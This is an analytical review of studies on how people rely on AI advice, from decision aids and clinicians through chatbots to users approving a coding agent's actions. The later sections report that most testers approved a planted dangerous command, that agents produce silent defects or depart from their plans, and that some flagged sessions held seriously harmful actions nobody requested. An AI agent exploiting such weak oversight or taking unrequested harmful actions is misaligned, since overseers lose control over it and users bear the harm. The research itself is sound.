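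If unnoticed errors are the main problem, ratings should become more informative when users learn which answers were right. In the mushroom experiment, participants got this feedback after every decision and reported more trust by the end, which was appropriate because the AI was much better than they were. None of these experiments compared rules and examples both with and without feedback. If feedback about the AI's errors led participants to prefer the examples, that would be good evidence that they prefer the rules only when they miss those errors.

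### Would anyone use the better design?

Ratings may predict whether people use a tool at all, even if they do not show how well people use it. Buçinca and colleagues expect fewer people to use systems with cognitive forcing because people will resist them. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because participants had to use whichever designs they received. Their stated wish to use the designs frequently differed by only 0.16 on a five-point scale, which was not significant, and stated intentions only roughly predict later use.

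Adoption does matter when two designs are about equally helpful. In the 2021 experiment, people chose the right ingredient 42% of the time without AI, 56% with simple explanations and 57% with forcing, so the simple designs added 14 percentage points and the forcing designs 15. If people who don't use the AI do as well as the unaided group, forcing would have to keep at least 14/15, or about 93%, of the users that a simple design would attract. If it kept fewer, the simple design would lead to more correct decisions overall, despite the greater over-reliance.

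A design that attracts more users can do more harm when the AI's errors matter most. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time unaided, 27% with forcing and 8% with simple explanations. In such cases, each extra user of either design would do worse than if she had worked alone, and much worse with the simple one. The simple design's popularity would therefore be a concern if a missed error could kill a patient while most of the AI's correct answers only confirmed what the doctor already knew.

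High ratings can also lead people to adopt a tool that does not help. Developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and most of them kept using the same code editor. Ratings matter less for adoption when an employer chooses the tool, though staff who dislike a compulsory step may rush through it.

Designers may be able to avoid some of the conflict between pleasing users and making them decide carefully. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it would probably improve the decision, which would require a way to predict those cases. Researchers can observe directly whether this would keep more users. Bogani and colleagues, for example, could see without asking for ratings that about a third of people never used the interactive features. In an experiment like the one on cognitive forcing,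 participants could try two designs and then choose one for a final round in which mistakes cost them money. Researchers would learn which design participants would adopt and, from their decisions in that round, whether they had chosen well.

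## Measuring reliance on chatbots, agents and professional tools

Most experiments on AI advice use participants who have no professional knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used lay participants, and that 7 used a simulated AI whose answers researchers had prepared in advance. Researchers in half of the studies acknowledged that their participants or tasks were a limitation. Reliance rates from such experiments may be a poor guide to how a radiologist or programmer uses an AI tool at work.

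A layperson looking at a mole has little knowledge with which to check the AI's answer, so she may accept more of its mistakes than a dermatologist would. She also has little to lose in a study. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, paid participants £4 plus £0.05 for each correct decision. Ten correct decisions earned only 50 pence extra, which gave participants little reason to check the AI's answer. But higher stakes might not help, since participants in the experiment on performance pressure used advice somewhat less well.

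*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of risky decisions. In several of them, the risk was only hypothetical. Only one study deliberately exposed participants to AI errors and measured what they did next. Their reliance fell less than their trust ratings, but the sizes of the two changes are hard to compare because they are on different scales.

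Results from experiments with many planted errors may also not carry over to ordinary use, where errors are rarer. Suppose a person accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice on yes-or-no questions. If the experimenters make half of the advice wrong, she will be right 70% of the time, 20 points better than the AI. If she accepts advice at the same rates from a tool that is right 98% of the time, she will be right about 80% of the time, 18 points worse than the tool. She would probably become less suspicious of the more accurate tool, but she might then accept a larger share of its wrong advice. An over-reliance rate measured with frequent errors could therefore be too low for ordinary use.

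Researchers also need cases with a known correct answer. If specialists have good reasons to disagree about a scan, an experimenter may have to leave it out, even though a doctor might want advice on exactly that scan.

### Four studies of clinicians

Campagner and colleagues analysed four studies of medical professionals. They report a total of 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, but the groups they describe add up to 314 people. Of these, 274 took part in the endoscopy study, so the combined results mostly describe people watching videos of the gut. The AI was right 70% to 80% of the time, and only the X-ray study used a trained model, so using professionals solved only one of the problems above.

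The clinicians gave a first answer before they saw the AI's, so the researchers could measure how far its advice moved them. They did this with an influence index, which uses agreement corrected for chance:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The index is the corrected agreement between the AI and people's final answers, minus the corrected agreement between the AI and their first answers. The dermatologist's answers matched the AI's on 60 of the 100 moles at first and 82 in the end. If she and the AI each called half of the moles malignant, they would agree on 50 by chance. Her corrected agreement would then rise from 0.20 to 0.64, so the index would be 0.44.

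| Study | Clinicians | Final answers matching the AI's | Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of all cases | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

Agreement was almost the same for X-rays and MRI scans, but people reading X-rays switched to the AI's answer about six times as often. The X-ray figures are rough because they come from seven orthopaedists who each judged 12 images. The index of zero for MRI scans is also doubtful. Every subgroup in that study had a value between 0.03 and 0.18, so the AI probably had a small influence on the radiologists.

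Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80% of the time. When they disagreed on a yes-or-no question, the AI would be right only slightly more than half the time. Unless the radiologists could tell when the AI was right, ignoring it barely lowered their accuracy, and a campaign that only made them switch more often would mostly replace their mistakes with the AI's.

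The researchers also try to measure reliance when a person and the AI agree from the start, which most measures of appropriate reliance leave out. They count agreement on a right answer as appropriate reliance if the person becomes more confident after seeing the advice, and agreement on a wrong answer as appropriate reliance if the person becomes less confident. This makes sensible use of information that other researchers discard. However, a radiologist who is already completely confident in a right answer cannot become more confident, and this lowers her score.

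The comparison with chance has a similar flaw. It assumes that confidence always rises or falls, so people whose confidence stays the same can appear to do worse than chance. The radiologists scored 0.28, while the chance level implied by the published figures was about 0.55. Some of this gap may arise because the AI's agreement left their confidence unchanged.

### When the advice is a page of text

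All these measures assume that a person either accepts the advice or does not. Suppose an AI drafts a letter about a patient. Eight of the letter's ten statements are right, but two, a dose and an appointment date, are wrong. The doctor corrects the date, rewrites three of the correct statements in her own style, misses the error in the dose and sends the letter. She has accepted some of the advice, but it is unclear how much.

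Researchers could score each statement separately. The doctor accepted one of the two wrong statements, so her over-reliance rate is 50%. Her under-reliance rate is 0% if rewriting a statement counts as accepting it, and 3/8, or 38%, if it does not. Both rates weight the dose and the date equally, although the dose matters more. Researchers cannot calculate a switch rate, because she did not write her own letter first.

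*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* adds that some answers are subjective and that people converse with language models. Each user's questions shape the advice they get, so two people with the same task may see different errors. Raees and Papangelis point out that an answer can be more valuable to one group of users than another. A patient may have no way to check a chatbot's medical answer, even if researchers know it is wrong.

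Researchers can instead record what people do with the text, but each of these behaviours has more than one explanation.

| Behaviour | What it may show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a source | Checking the answer | Interest in the subject |
| Editing the text | Correcting errors | Changing the style |
| Asking a follow-up question | Doubt about the answer | Wanting more detail |
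| Accepting a planted error | Failing to notice it | Not caring about an artificial task |

### Sources and follow-up questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used several of these measures together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw prepared responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of which gave the wrong answer. Some responses explained the answer with supporting details, and some linked to sources. Participants also said whether they would ask a follow-up question.

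| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answer accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Would ask a follow-up, right answer | 71% | 28% | 34% | 13% |
| Would ask a follow-up, wrong answer | 65% | 28% | 47% | 26% |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible, and the result does not show that chatbot users generally prefer wrong answers. The differences between columns are more informative than the rates themselves. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

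When answers came with only an explanation, people were equally likely to want to ask a follow-up question whether the answer was right or wrong, but with sources they wanted to ask one more often when it was wrong. A raw count of follow-up questions would be misleading, though, because people wanted to ask them most after a bare answer, when they may just have wanted a reason. Ratings were no better a guide to errors. Without sources, people rated the justification in explained answers at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong.

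Clicking on a source seems a more direct sign of checking. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. A log of clicks would have counted everyone who opened a source as having checked, but 63% of them still accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were mostly accurate.

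People could sometimes have found the error without leaving the page. One wrong answer was that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, but the response put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

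### Scoring the steps

Advice from a language model often depends on several smaller judgements, and a person may accept some and reject others. He and colleagues tried to measure reliance on these smaller judgements. They asked 233 people whether ten claims were true, using documents from Wikipedia. An AI system had split each claim into three smaller facts. For example, to check one claim about a trade agreement, people had to find out whether the agreement was a treaty, whether it was meant to extend the trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization had joined it.

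Everyone gave a first answer, saw the AI's verdict and could revise. Two groups judged each claim as a whole, and one of these also saw the AI's steps with its verdict. The other two groups judged the three facts one by one before giving their first answer, then saw the AI's steps. One of these two groups also had to rate how useful each document was. The AI was wrong on three claims. The table averages the published results for each claim.

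| Group | Final answers matching the AI's | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim, AI's verdict only | 80% | 86% | 34% |
| Whole claim, AI's steps shown | 83% | 86% | 24% |
| Fact by fact | 75% | 80% | 34% |
| Fact by fact, documents rated | 72% | 74% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that working through a claim fact by fact can help when the AI is misleading. It did help compared with judging the whole claim and then seeing the AI's steps. But people who saw only the AI's verdict did just as well when the AI was wrong and better when it was right. Working fact by fact mainly seems to have undone the harm from showing the AI's steps, and it made people reject more good advice.

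People judged 73% of the smaller facts correctly, and their ratings of the documents matched an expert's 64% of the time. He et al. call these figures appropriate reliance at the level of steps and evidence. However, participants judged the facts before seeing the AI's answers to them, so the 73% measures how well they checked facts, not how they responded to advice. Participants who scored in the top half on this measure also gave more correct final answers (70% against 58%), which is unsurprising if they were better at checking facts.

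They did rely on the AI to split up the claim and find the documents. The experiment could not test whether they would notice a badly chosen set of steps, because the researchers kept only claims that the AI had split correctly. Testing this would require planting errors in the steps, such as a missing fact that makes a false claim look true.

At the end, participants completed four parts of Körber's trust questionnaire. The workflow had no significant effect on their scores for any part, although it significantly changed how often they agreed with the AI. The results for two parts came close to the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues set because they were testing several hypotheses, so a small effect on trust is possible. But on the part that measures trust itself, the workflow explained about 1% of the variation, while participants' general propensity to trust machines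 explained 48%.

### Overseeing an agent

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, so its user must decide what to inspect as well as what to believe. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) separates perceived, behavioural and effective oversight, which are roughly how well people think they supervised the agent, what they did to check its work and whether they caught its errors. In the experiment, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, obvious failures or silent defects (errors in work that seemed fine).

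Participants who missed the silent defects in the code were often very confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misinterpreted evidence of it. An activity log would have recorded that they tested the code, but to judge whether a check was useful, researchers had to know what the defect was and whether the check could expose it.

Experienced developers have similar difficulties. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which developers assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests, and treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Both shortcuts save time and probably work in most cases, but they fail when the tests don't cover the error or the agent departs from its plan.

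*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) introduced an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. A company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the design a success.

### Approvals in usage logs

Developers of agents can observe oversight on a much larger scale than any experiment allows. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve actions before it carried them out. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. They may think plans are more worth reading, or they may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they want something different.

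An approval rate, like an agreement rate, does not measure whether users reject the right requests. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a programmer who rejects 30 could have caught all five or none.

Anthropic therefore also tested people with a planted error. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, so low a catch rate for a command meant to be obvious is strong evidence that many people approve such requests without reading them properly.

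Each tester saw only one dangerous command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. The drop suggests growing complacency, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Researchers could rule this out by randomizing when each tester sees the command and including only people who complete the whole session.

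Other usage logs show how oversight varies with users' experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for problems.

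This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of how closely users watch the agent. A new user who has to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt it. People also interrupt for reasons other than errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up, so the figures do not measure how much any one user changed.

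A falling review rate can reflect either justified trust or complacency. In the invented example below, a user halves the share of an agent's actions that she reviews. Both before and after this change, she catches half of the errors in the actions she reviews.

| | Errors per 100 actions | Actions reviewed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 80% | 3.0 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 2 | 40% | 1.6 |
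| Later, if the agent has not improved | 5 | 40% | 4.0 |

The log of reviews would be identical in the last two rows. Although she reviews less, she misses fewer errors than before if the agent has improved this much, and more if it has not. The effect also depends on how good her reviews are. If she caught only 13.6% of the errors in the actions she reviewed, halving her reviews of an unchanged agent would raise the number missed only from about 4.5 to 4.7.

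Some of Anthropic's figures cover both oversight and results. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that they were right to intervene less. But the success rate may not account for harmful side effects or unnoticed defects, and Anthropic's staff probably know the agent's weaknesses better than most users do.

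Logs of actual harm tend to cover unusual sessions. Among manually approved sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate for all manually approved sessions could be far lower. To estimate it, a company could have experts examine a random sample of actions, including those that users approved and those they never reviewed. The experts would need enough time to test the work, since a quick look would miss the same silent defects that users miss.
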